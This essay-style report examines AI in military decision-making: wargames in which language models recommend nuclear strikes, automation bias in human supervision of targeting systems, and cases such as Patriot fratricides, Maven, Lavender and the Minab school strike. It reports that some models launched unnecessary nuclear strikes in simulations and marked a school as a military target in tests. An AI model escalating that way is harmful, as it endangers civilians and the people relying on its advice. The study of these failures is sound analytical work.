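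In one version of the game, the country was already certain to win without the strike. GPT-5.2 launched the strike in all 30 English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched it in 40% of its runs. When Touchent kept the strategic situation the same but instructed the model to write out all its analysis in English, that rate rose to 93%.

The refusals suggest that the game exaggerates the danger, since a model might not recommend a launch to an official who asked plainly. But an army could describe a real war in abstract, game-like language, either to avoid the refusals or out of habit. Jensen and colleagues add that a deployed system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and could behave differently from the models they tested. Armies would have to test that system and retest it after every update.

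How closely models match human decisions depends on who the human players are as well as on the game. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with students at American universities in four simulated crises, including one over Taiwan and one over Greenland and the Arctic. Each group of students played a country or an organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round. The models received the same briefings and options. They picked the same action as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round and 16 to 33% of the time in the second.

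Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' choices between 17 and 33% of the time. By the second round, the models' choices matched the students' about that often. This does not mean the models chose worse because, as Solopova and colleagues say, agreement measures similarity and not quality, and nobody knows how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first.

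National-security experts are a better comparison with AI systems than students are, but they also know that nobody will die if they lose a game. Jensen and colleagues did not use human players because experts disagree so sharply that a fair sample would have to be large. Even a large sample would show only what experts choose, and their choices could be wrong.

Errors are easier to measure in battlefield targeting than in nuclear decisions. After a strike, investigators can sometimes establish who was in the targeted car, as they did in Kabul, so they can count the errors of people and machines against the same facts. After a nuclear crisis, they may never learn whether a different decision would have been better. An experiment could therefore eventually support premise 3 for some kinds of targeting, but it is hard to imagine one that would support it for nuclear decisions.

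### Whether models inherit human biases

McDermott's warning that AI would repeat human errors applies most easily to recognition software. People choose and label the training images, and if they tend to label men in robes as fighters, the program will learn to do the same.

Language models learn from far more varied material, and it is harder to trace what they have picked up. Touchent's experiment provides a recent measurement. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the version of the game in which the strike was unnecessary, varied the language of the prompt, and separately told the model which language to reason in. Each figure is the share of 30 runs in which it launched:

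| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Reasoning in Japanese made much more difference than reading the prompt in Japanese. The Japanese reasoning often mentioned moral costs or millions of lives, neither of which was in the prompt. Touchent attributes this to Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, much of which describes the experience of being bombed. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, for people and things that the bomb irradiated, including surviving pianos and streetcars.

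Touchent's explanation is plausible but unproven, because outsiders cannot inspect the training data and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The effect appeared only in the three Claude models and one of Google's, while the other five launched in most runs regardless of language. Still, the rational answer to a strategic question should not depend on the language used to reason about it. If Touchent is right, the model learned something from human writing that made it more restrained in this case.

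The experiment does not test any of the classic cognitive biases, though some of its results could be mistaken for evidence of them. GPT-5.2's nuclear gambles as a deadline approached may have been good play, because under Payne's rules a player about to lose had nothing further to lose by escalating. The gambles are therefore not clear evidence of the human habit of taking risks to avoid a certain loss, although they resemble it. Payne also compares the models' poor predictions to the misperceptions that Jervis found among statesmen. GPT-5.2's predictions tended to underestimate the aggression it met, while Gemini's tended to overestimate it, so the models did not share one inherited error.

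Jensen and colleagues found that the models' advice differed greatly between countries. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. This could reflect prejudice in the training data, but states do have different nuclear policies, and a quarter of the answers for China referred to its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the difference a bias, since that would require knowing how often each country ought to make nuclear threats.

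### What Anthropic said about its own models

Early in 2026 the US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, demanded that AI companies let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic, whose Claude models the department already used for intelligence analysis and operational planning, refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Explaining the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day.

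The first claim is about error rates and implies that the third premise of the argument from human error is currently false. The second is close to the argument from human judgement. The company later said, in a statement quoted by TechCentral.ie, that using current models in this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians.

The government's public reply was mostly about Amodei. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior department official, accused him of wanting to control the American military personally. That accusation has no bearing on whether the models are reliable.

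Amodei's statement deserves some weight because it put government business at risk. Companies usually exaggerate what their products can do, as Schwarz and Renic complain, but his company did the opposite. However, a reputation for caution also has commercial value, and the statement contains no test results. It concerns general-purpose models such as Claude, so it is not evidence about a ship's gun that shoots down missiles or a drone that follows a tank.

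Amodei did not reject autonomous weapons in principle. He called the partly autonomous weapons in Ukraine vital and thought fully autonomous ones might also be critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make its systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

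## Human supervision of automated targeting

Armed forces usually answer doubts about a machine's reliability by having a person check its work. Somebody must approve a decision-support system's recommendation before anything happens, whereas a weapon in automatic mode fires unless somebody stops it in time. Either way, the supervisor has to judge the machine's output, often under the same pressures that make soldiers misjudge targets. The argument from human error therefore gives reason to expect supervisors to err too, and anyone who relies on the argument from human judgement has to show that supervisors catch enough mistakes to matter.

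### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In a *commission error*, the supervisor follows a wrong recommendation, for example by firing at an airliner because the screen labels it hostile. In an *omission error*, the supervisor fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, an officer who expects the software to flag protected buildings might approve a strike on a hospital because no flag appeared. This is an omission error even though it results in an attack.

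Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault: rejecting a machine's output even though it is more accurate than the alternative. Ignoring a machine is not always algorithm aversion, because a lookout who identifies ships correctly 90% of the time has good reason to overrule a program that is right 70% of the time.

A more accurate machine can make automation bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake when the machine is accurate, so someone who has checked 500 recommendations and found two mistakes will probably start to skim.

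More automation bias does not have to mean more wrongful attacks, as these invented figures show:

| Situation | Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share the reviewer catches | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate tool, alert reviewer | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 99% accurate tool, complacent reviewer | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| The second tool at 90% accuracy in a new place, same reviewer | 100 | 10% | 90 |

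In normal conditions the better tool more than halves the number of wrongful attacks, although its reviewer does almost nothing useful. This becomes a problem if the army moves to a region where the tool works less well and the reviewer keeps trusting it. The argument from human judgement is that a person will help in unforeseen conditions like these, but a long run of good results may have led the reviewer to stop checking.

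### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Kahn and colleagues cite the 1988 shooting down of Iran Air flight 655 as an example of the possible consequences of algorithm aversion. In their account, the Aegis combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

The US Navy's official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not support that account. Aegis tracked the aircraft accurately and recorded that it was climbing. It also picked up the airliner's transponder code, a type that civilian aircraft use but military aircraft can use too. The sailors had to work out what kind of aircraft it was because Aegis did not.

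One of them reported a different code, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship's recordings show no such code from the airliner. Investigators thought he had probably left his equipment set to read signals from the airport at Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft may have been on the ground. Other sailors told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. One officer warned that it might be a commercial flight. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and Rogers had only a few minutes to decide. All 290 people on the airliner died.

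The crew therefore misread correct data rather than overruling a correct identification. The investigators thought that stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to an expected attack had played a large part. The equipment made these mistakes easier because its large screens did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from small numerical displays and notice how it changed. In a 1992 thesis for the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway suggested another cause. The network linking American ships had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude. Problems like these call for clearer displays more than for greater trust in the machine, and the navy's TADMUS programme later tried to eliminate them through better design.

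Fifteen years later, crews of the Patriot air-defence system trusted incorrect classifications. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base and killed both airmen. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this classification were too broad and that the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications that would have given it a wider picture of the sky. According to the board, American crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

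On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot crews shot down two aircraft, about one per 20,000 flights, though many of those flights never came near a Patriot. Including the nine missiles, the crews fired at 11 targets, so nearly one in five was friendly. As with nuclear alarms in quiet periods, crews should doubt a hostile classification when almost everything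 in the sky is friendly.

Telling crews to trust their machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it could also get people killed when the missile is real. That advice would have done little for the passengers on Iran Air 655, because the sailors who misread the data thought they were reporting what their instruments showed.

### West Point cadets and AI advice

Kahn and colleagues tested whether military students handle a machine's advice better than other young people. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to take a survey, and 236 completed it. They compared the cadets with 702 people from a 2022 survey of nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

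Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They judged from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds per round. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and participants could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

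They measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice. In the rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. In a second analysis, which included only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. In both analyses, cadets were about half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice.

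Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public treated the two almost alike. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was a human or a machine. A good supervisor should behave roughly as the cadets did, since testing is a better reason to trust an adviser than its being a human or a machine.

The result on algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is the more common error. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people doing five easier rounds, about 45% of them with AI advice, would produce about 1,580 rounds, and the paper's total for the public is 1,592, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI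 agreed with the participant. If so, participants who answered correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed would count as averse. Since the AI was right about half the time, 45% would also be close to the highest figure possible.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, close to chance, against 77% for the cadets, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores. However, the surveys were three years apart, and in between many people began using chatbots and saw them make mistakes. The cadets were all at an American academy, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better results, but accept that they cannot prove it.

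The experiment covers only commission errors, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention. It also does not reproduce the months of nearly perfect performance that can make a reviewer less vigilant. It is useful evidence that automation bias varies between groups and may respond to training, but it cannot show how often a tired officer would approve a wrong target after weeks of war.

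### Selective trust in a nuclear exercise

Leaders in a nuclear crisis would also have to decide whether to believe their software, and there is even less evidence about them. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop run by the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European officials and specialists. The participants included military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Each group played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round used ordinary intelligence and diplomacy. The second added AI-generated misinformation, faked recordings and cyber disruption. In the third, software also warned the players where bias might enter their decisions, without telling them what to do.

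Pogrebna and Paul report that players embraced the AI when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not. One participant said the AI "gave us confidence", while another complained that they did not know what it was optimising for. The most confident speaker often led the discussion, whatever the data showed.

The workshop produced observations rather than measurements, and its organisers had asked participants to look for bias, which made them more likely to report it. All groups played the rounds in the same order, so practice could account for any improvement in the third. Selective trust is still plausible, because it is confirmation bias applied to a machine. It would also explain how the same person can show automation bias at one time and algorithm aversion at another. Selective trust would make supervision least useful when the person and the machine make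 the same mistake. A leader who expects an attack would accept a false warning and might dispute a correct all-clear. Governments' pledges to keep a human in charge of nuclear launch do not address this problem.

### Maven and Lavender

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports on one screen. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, and that the system can suggest targets, rank ways of attacking them and calculate the fuel and munitions required. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarise documents for it. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials said they relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons in the American campaign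 against Iran that began in February 2026.

Kahn and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 people using Maven at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many of those 2,000 presumably spent their time moving information around, and the army loses little by doing without them. But a smaller staff has fewer people who might recognise a building or question a file.

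American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the strikes long before and teams worked in parallel, so this average does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when. Whether they had time to make those decisions properly depends on how many targets each person had to approve and what information they saw, which the military has not published.

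The evidence on Israel's Lavender is more specific but disputed. The figure of 20 seconds per check comes from an intelligence source quoted in a 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. In a footnote citing a Washington Post article, Kahn and colleagues call the claim that reviewers had only seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept.

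Both explanations can be true. When commanders accept a lower level of confidence, the software marks more people, and reviewers have less time for each unless the army adds staff. +972 also reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Checking each person for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours, while checking each for ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 reviewers could finish in about eight weeks. If the short checks happened, a shortage of staff would do little to justify them.

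Longer checks would not necessarily be better, however. A reviewer who confirms only that the target is male will notice when the software has wrongly selected a woman, but not when it has confused two men with similar names. Even an hour's review could miss that error if the reviewer only reread the data that misled the software, so the reviewer needs evidence from another source.

### The school in Minab

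On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead.

It is fairly clear that outdated intelligence led to the strike on the school, which stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), satellite images had since shown walls, separate entrances and a playground, but the main targeting database still listed a military site. An analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that did not connect to that database. Cohen's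 sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* say that, much closer to the strike, senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date because they were in a hurry to supply targets.

Most of these details come from unnamed officials. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or released the Pentagon's findings. In October, the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime.

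Journalists have given two accounts of AI's role. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They said the compound had probably been on a target list the military compiled over decades, and that human reviewers failed to notice that part of the compound had become a school. In the autumn, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had found too much reliance on AI. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg's account as relayed by Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

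The accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. Some people could have entered the error in the database, and others could have missed it because they expected the software to flag it. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff made a deadly omission error without any wrong recommendation from the machine. But the investigators' report is not public, and nothing published so far shows that an AI system picked out the school or classified it as a military site. The Decoder reports that Claude, running in Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this does not establish that the school was one of them.

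Albergotti also writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Later tests are evidence against this, at least for models that work from images. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that the evaluation company Vals showed AI models satellite images taken as recently as 2025, and many models regularly marked the school as a military objective. Claude Opus 5.5 did so most often. Anthropic replied that the test measured image recognition and not any real military operation. The test therefore does not show what happened in February, but it suggests that relying on such a model for the final check would not reliably have saved the school.

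Supervisors also need to learn from their failures. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered a full review of the intelligence, the third stage of its usual damage assessment, and that only a handful of officers could see what the people involved had told investigators. This left commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran without the lessons of the worst strike. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace the review.

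### Three standards for human involvement

The NGO Article 36 introduced the phrase *meaningful human control* in 2013. States still disagree about what it requires, but under most versions a person must understand how the weapon behaves, know enough about the target and its surroundings, and be able to intervene. Some also limit how long the weapon may operate and over how large an area, so that the situation cannot change too much after someone switches it on.

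The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the US government's view, what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not require a person to approve each target, and a commander's decision to send a weapon into a certain area might be enough. It does require realistic testing, and senior officials must approve some kinds of weapon before the military develops or fields them.

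Heller calls his alternative *meaningful human certification*. Before a weapon is deployed, people would apply his test of whether it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do. If it passed, nobody would need to supervise each attack.

| Standard | When human judgement matters most | A mistake it could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | During each use of the weapon | The supervisor trusts a wrong classification |
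| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Whenever the state considers it appropriate | The state sets the level too low |
| Meaningful human certification | Before deployment | The situation differs from the tests |

Heller's proposal takes account of automation bias. Certifiers can work for months in safety, with records of thousands of trials, while a Patriot crew has a minute and believes a missile is coming. But an institution can ignore its test results. According to John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, tests had shown before 2003 that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, and the army had not solved the problem. Certifying a missile or its guidance software would also not have protected the school in Minab, where the missile apparently went where the planners sent it. To prevent that strike, certifiers would have had to examine the database and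 the habits of the people using it.

Human control also failed in these cases. The Tornado's attackers could have held fire, and people approved the strike on Minab. Supporters of meaningful human control can fairly reply that control without enough time or good information was not meaningful. But that standard is hard to apply unless somebody says in advance how much time and what information a supervisor needs.

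One way to find out whether supervisors catch a machine's mistakes is to test them together. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. An army could slip known mistakes into the recommendations its staff review in exercises, including strikes on schools that the software does not flag, and count how many they catch. A team that caught 5% would not be exercising meaningful control, however long it spent on each file. The test would also serve Heller's purposes, since a state that wants to replace its supervisors ought to know what they contribute.

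### The Geneva conference of November 2026

For more than ten years, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The treaty's 128 member states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding. A group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend its legal status.

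*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them. Decisions require consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked a commitment. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states proposed formal treaty negotiations but failed to win enough support, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026.

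Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before. Both reactions have merit. Earlier mandates had mostly produced discussion, and this one calls for a text, but the states most opposed to a binding treaty can still refuse one in 2028.

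Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the experts had agreed before the conference on elements of a possible instrument. Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 draft under which states were to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. However, rules on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Maven and Lavender, because a person still approves each target, even if the approval takes only seconds.

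## Whether fewer errors would justify delegation

Suppose an army proved, in independently checked trials, that an autonomous weapon makes fewer wrongful attacks than its soldiers. The argument from human error would then depend only on its fourth premise, that the decision to attack may be left to whatever causes less wrongful harm. That premise is open to doubt because a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths, and some critics deny that fewer deaths would settle the question.

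### Heller's relational standard

Under Heller's standard, the state has to show that an autonomous weapon would obey the law at least as well as human soldiers in the same situation. The weapon doesn't have to obey the law perfectly or reach a fixed score. Applying this standard requires measuring what soldiers and machines can do now, comparing them in each situation, and estimating how much each will improve.

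States would struggle to agree on a fixed acceptable error rate. Bo asks whether a weapon would become inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50% or 70%, and finds no agreement. Comparing the weapons' errors with those of humans avoids this problem, and even opponents of the weapons accept the comparison as a first test. Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, writes that demanding perfect compliance would be too strict, since people make a disconcerting number of mistakes. He imagines a version of the Turing test in which experts try to tell from the results of attacks whether a person or a machine chose the targets.

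The standard does not specify which humans the machine has to match. Suppose an exhausted recruit attacks wrongly 20% of the time, a rested professional 5%, and a machine 10%. The machine would meet the standard if compared with the recruit, but not with the professional. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, two critics whom Heller cites, compare the machine with a "competent and conscientious" soldier. Heller refers to human soldiers without specifying which ones, and most of his evidence concerns their failings. The sensible comparison is with the soldiers the army would otherwise send, assuming they have the rest and equipment it could reasonably give them.

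### The exchange between Heller and his critics

Schwarz and Renic accuse Heller of comparing real soldiers with "an imagined system of perfect rationality". They cite the systems theorist Stafford Beer, who saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it constantly fails to do. By that standard, a weapon should be judged only by how it behaves in the field. They also point to medicine, where AI tools for diagnosis and prediction have had mixed results, often because developers promised too much.

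Heller answers that his belief in better machines is a prediction that may prove wrong, and that the state still bears the burden of proof. The second point is a good one. A hypothetical machine cannot be tested against human performance, so the standard itself does not favour machines.

Heller's prediction is harder to defend. In 2023 he wrote that it was "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons obeyed the law better than soldiers. Two years later he acknowledged that the technology might never get that far. He also claims that his position is falsifiable and his critics' is not. But a forecast that machines will do better "one day" has no date, so no failure could refute it. Schwarz and Renic call it an open question whether engineers will overcome the technical problems, which is not the faith in permanent human superiority that Heller attributes to them.

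Bo raises a different problem, the lack of statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's. Heller concedes that psychologists cannot reproduce combat, but says their experiments still indicate how likely soldiers are to make mistakes. He adds that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot.

This evidence does not show how often soldiers attack the wrong person in combat. Error rates from experiments do not carry over to combat. Shooting statistics measure how often soldiers hit what they aim at, which matters for bystanders, but not whether they aimed at the right person. Heller cites figures for the share of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq that resulted from misidentification. Turning that share into an error rate would also require knowing how many attacks there were and how many of them were lawful.

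So Bo is right about the present evidence. Heller's standard requires the state to prove that its machine does at least as well as its soldiers. Although Heller does not draw this conclusion, a state that has never counted its soldiers' errors cannot yet meet that standard. An army could start counting them by investigating a random sample of its own strikes, including the ones nobody complained about.

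Heller responds that his critics' doubts about training data and testing also apply to soldiers. He says the objection works only if the problem is less serious for soldiers, and that his critics have not shown this.

Machines should not be held to a standard of testing that soldiers could not meet. But asking critics who doubt the tests to prove something about soldiers shifts the burden of proof. If the standard is that a machine must be as good as a soldier, the state has to show that it is. Military training is only part of what a soldier knows. A recruit has spent at least eighteen years learning how farmers, delivery drivers and frightened children behave, while a recognition program has only its data. Machines are easier to test in one respect because every copy of a program is the same. A good result for one copy is therefore evidence about all of them, while one soldier's good result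 is weak evidence about the next.

Bo's most important objection is that people and machines shouldn't be compared as alternatives, because most armies plan to combine them. Errors by one then contribute to errors by the other. For example, a programmer's assumption about suspicious phone use becomes the machine's recommendation, which an officer then approves. Bo thinks the useful question is how well particular combinations work. Heller answers that some states, especially poorer ones, will simply replace soldiers with autonomous weapons, and he mentions Ukraine. Where people and machines do work together, he wants humans in the loop only if the machine can't be trusted.

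That rule is too simple, because a person and a machine may make different mistakes. Suppose a soldier alone wrongly attacks 10 in 100 harmless people, and a machine alone 5 in 100. The machine passes Heller's test. But if the two made their errors independently and had to agree before firing, they would wrongly attack only 1 in 200. Much of this benefit would be lost if one copied the other's judgment, as with two officers who must both approve an attack, and requiring agreement would also let more real attackers through. Still, the serious alternative to an autonomous weapon is often a soldier using the same sensors and software. A state that wants to remove the soldier should have to show that the machine does better alone than the two do together.

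### Wood on reliability

The philosopher Nathan Wood doubts that a machine has a reliability of its own to compare. He argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that a weapon is reliable only for a given task and user. A rifle, for example, may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. A novice's rifle may also jam more often than a trained marine's, because the novice doesn't keep sand out of it.

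The same applies to autonomous weapons. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area, and it usually cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. This does not matter over a battlefield with no civilian transmitters, but if an officer fires the missile near a town, it may destroy the wrong building while working as designed. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the officer. More complex weapons also depend on the people who maintain, load and program them, and who respond when the enemy jams their signals.

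Wood concludes that nobody can directly compare a machine's reliability with a human's, and that the proper comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. This weakens Heller's argument less than it might seem to, because he already compares performance in particular situations. He would need to include the crew in his description of each situation.

The addition makes his standard harder to meet. A manufacturer's engineers might test a drone in a desert, and a foreign army might then fly it over snow with crews who have had two weeks' training. The engineers' results would be poor evidence about that army's attacks. Heller expects the states that buy weapons ready-made to use them as replacements for soldiers, and those states may be the least able to repeat the tests.

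Wood's argument also counts against blanket bans. He thinks it might be acceptable to send fully autonomous drones to clear an enemy trench, within a small area and a short period, because artillery crews already shell trenches without making a new decision for each shell. But he goes too far if he means that general test results are useless. A weapon that picks the wrong target a third of the time in ideal conditions is unlikely to be acceptable in a sandstorm, whoever is using it.

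### Error rates and the number of attacks

Even an error rate that covers the right crews and conditions does not show how many people will die, because that also depends on the number of attacks. Soldiers who are wrong in 10% of 100 attacks make 10 wrongful attacks. Machines that are wrong in 5% of 1,000 attacks make 50, five times as many despite having half the error rate.

The number of attacks might not rise, though. An army might use the machines only to do what its soldiers would have done:

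| Who attacks | Attacks | Error rate | Wrongful attacks | Correct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| Machines, for the same military result | about 95 | 5% | about 5 | 90 |
| Machines, attacking ten times as often | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |

Even if machines halved the error rate, the number of wrongful attacks would not fall if the total number of attacks doubled or more. There are reasons to expect a large rise in attacks. Machines do not need rest, losing a drone is less serious for an army than losing a pilot, and software can propose targets faster than a staff of analysts could. Schwarz and Renic argue that the designers of such systems prioritize speed and volume because these make an army more lethal.

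Bo also worries about the speed and scale of AI targeting. Heller treats this as a worry about automation bias, and replies that too much trust does harm only when the machine's recommendations are inaccurate. This reply misses part of the problem, because accurate attacks on lawful targets also kill civilians. If the correct attacks in the table killed an average of one bystander for every five attacks, 90 would kill 18 bystanders and 950 would kill 190, perhaps all lawfully. Heller himself says that the law of war authorises as much violence as it restrains.

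A supporter could answer that 950 correct attacks in a month might end a war that would otherwise last for years. That may sometimes happen, but the army might instead run out of important targets and start attacking minor ones, where a mistake is more likely and success is worth less. The comparison should therefore cover all the harm over a whole campaign, which a trial on a test range cannot measure.

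### A thousand copies of the same fault

An average error rate also does not show how the errors are distributed. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who has written widely about autonomous weapons, takes up this problem in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for an American think tank. He assumes that the weapon obeys the law under most conditions, and he thinks some autonomous weapons could already operate lawfully, for instance underwater, where there are no civilians. He is concerned about what happens when such a weapon meets conditions its designers did not expect.

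The damage from a failure depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the weapon keeps failing before somebody can correct it. A person who approves each attack can stop after the first bad one, but an unsupervised weapon could continue until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type would have the same fault, so a bug, a hacker or an enemy trick could make many of them attack the wrong targets at once. In the worst case, which Scharre calls mass fratricide, large numbers of weapons would attack their own side.

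A force can make few errors on average and still make many at once, as an invented example shows. Each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1% chance of making a wrongful attack on any given day, independently of the others. Together they make about 10 a day, and almost never more than 25. An army replaces them with 1,000 copies of one machine, which make no errors except on 1 day in 200, when an unusual condition causes every copy to make a wrongful attack. The machines average five wrongful attacks a day, half as many as the soldiers, but in a typical 200-day period all 1,000 of their wrongful attacks happen on the same day.

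If only the total number of errors matters, the machines are still better. Heller takes this view of unpredictable errors, and asks what the moral objection could be if they kill fewer civilians than soldiers' predictable errors do. One answer is that a thousand wrongful attacks in a day might destroy an allied unit or convince a neighbouring state that it is under attack, while the same number spread over months would not.

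The army may also not know its machines' true error rate. Watching 1,000 soldiers for one day gives it something like 1,000 separate observations, while watching 1,000 identical machines in the same conditions gives it little more than one. In the example, a trial lasting 100 days would have a 61% chance of finding no errors, and the army would then be using a seriously flawed weapon.

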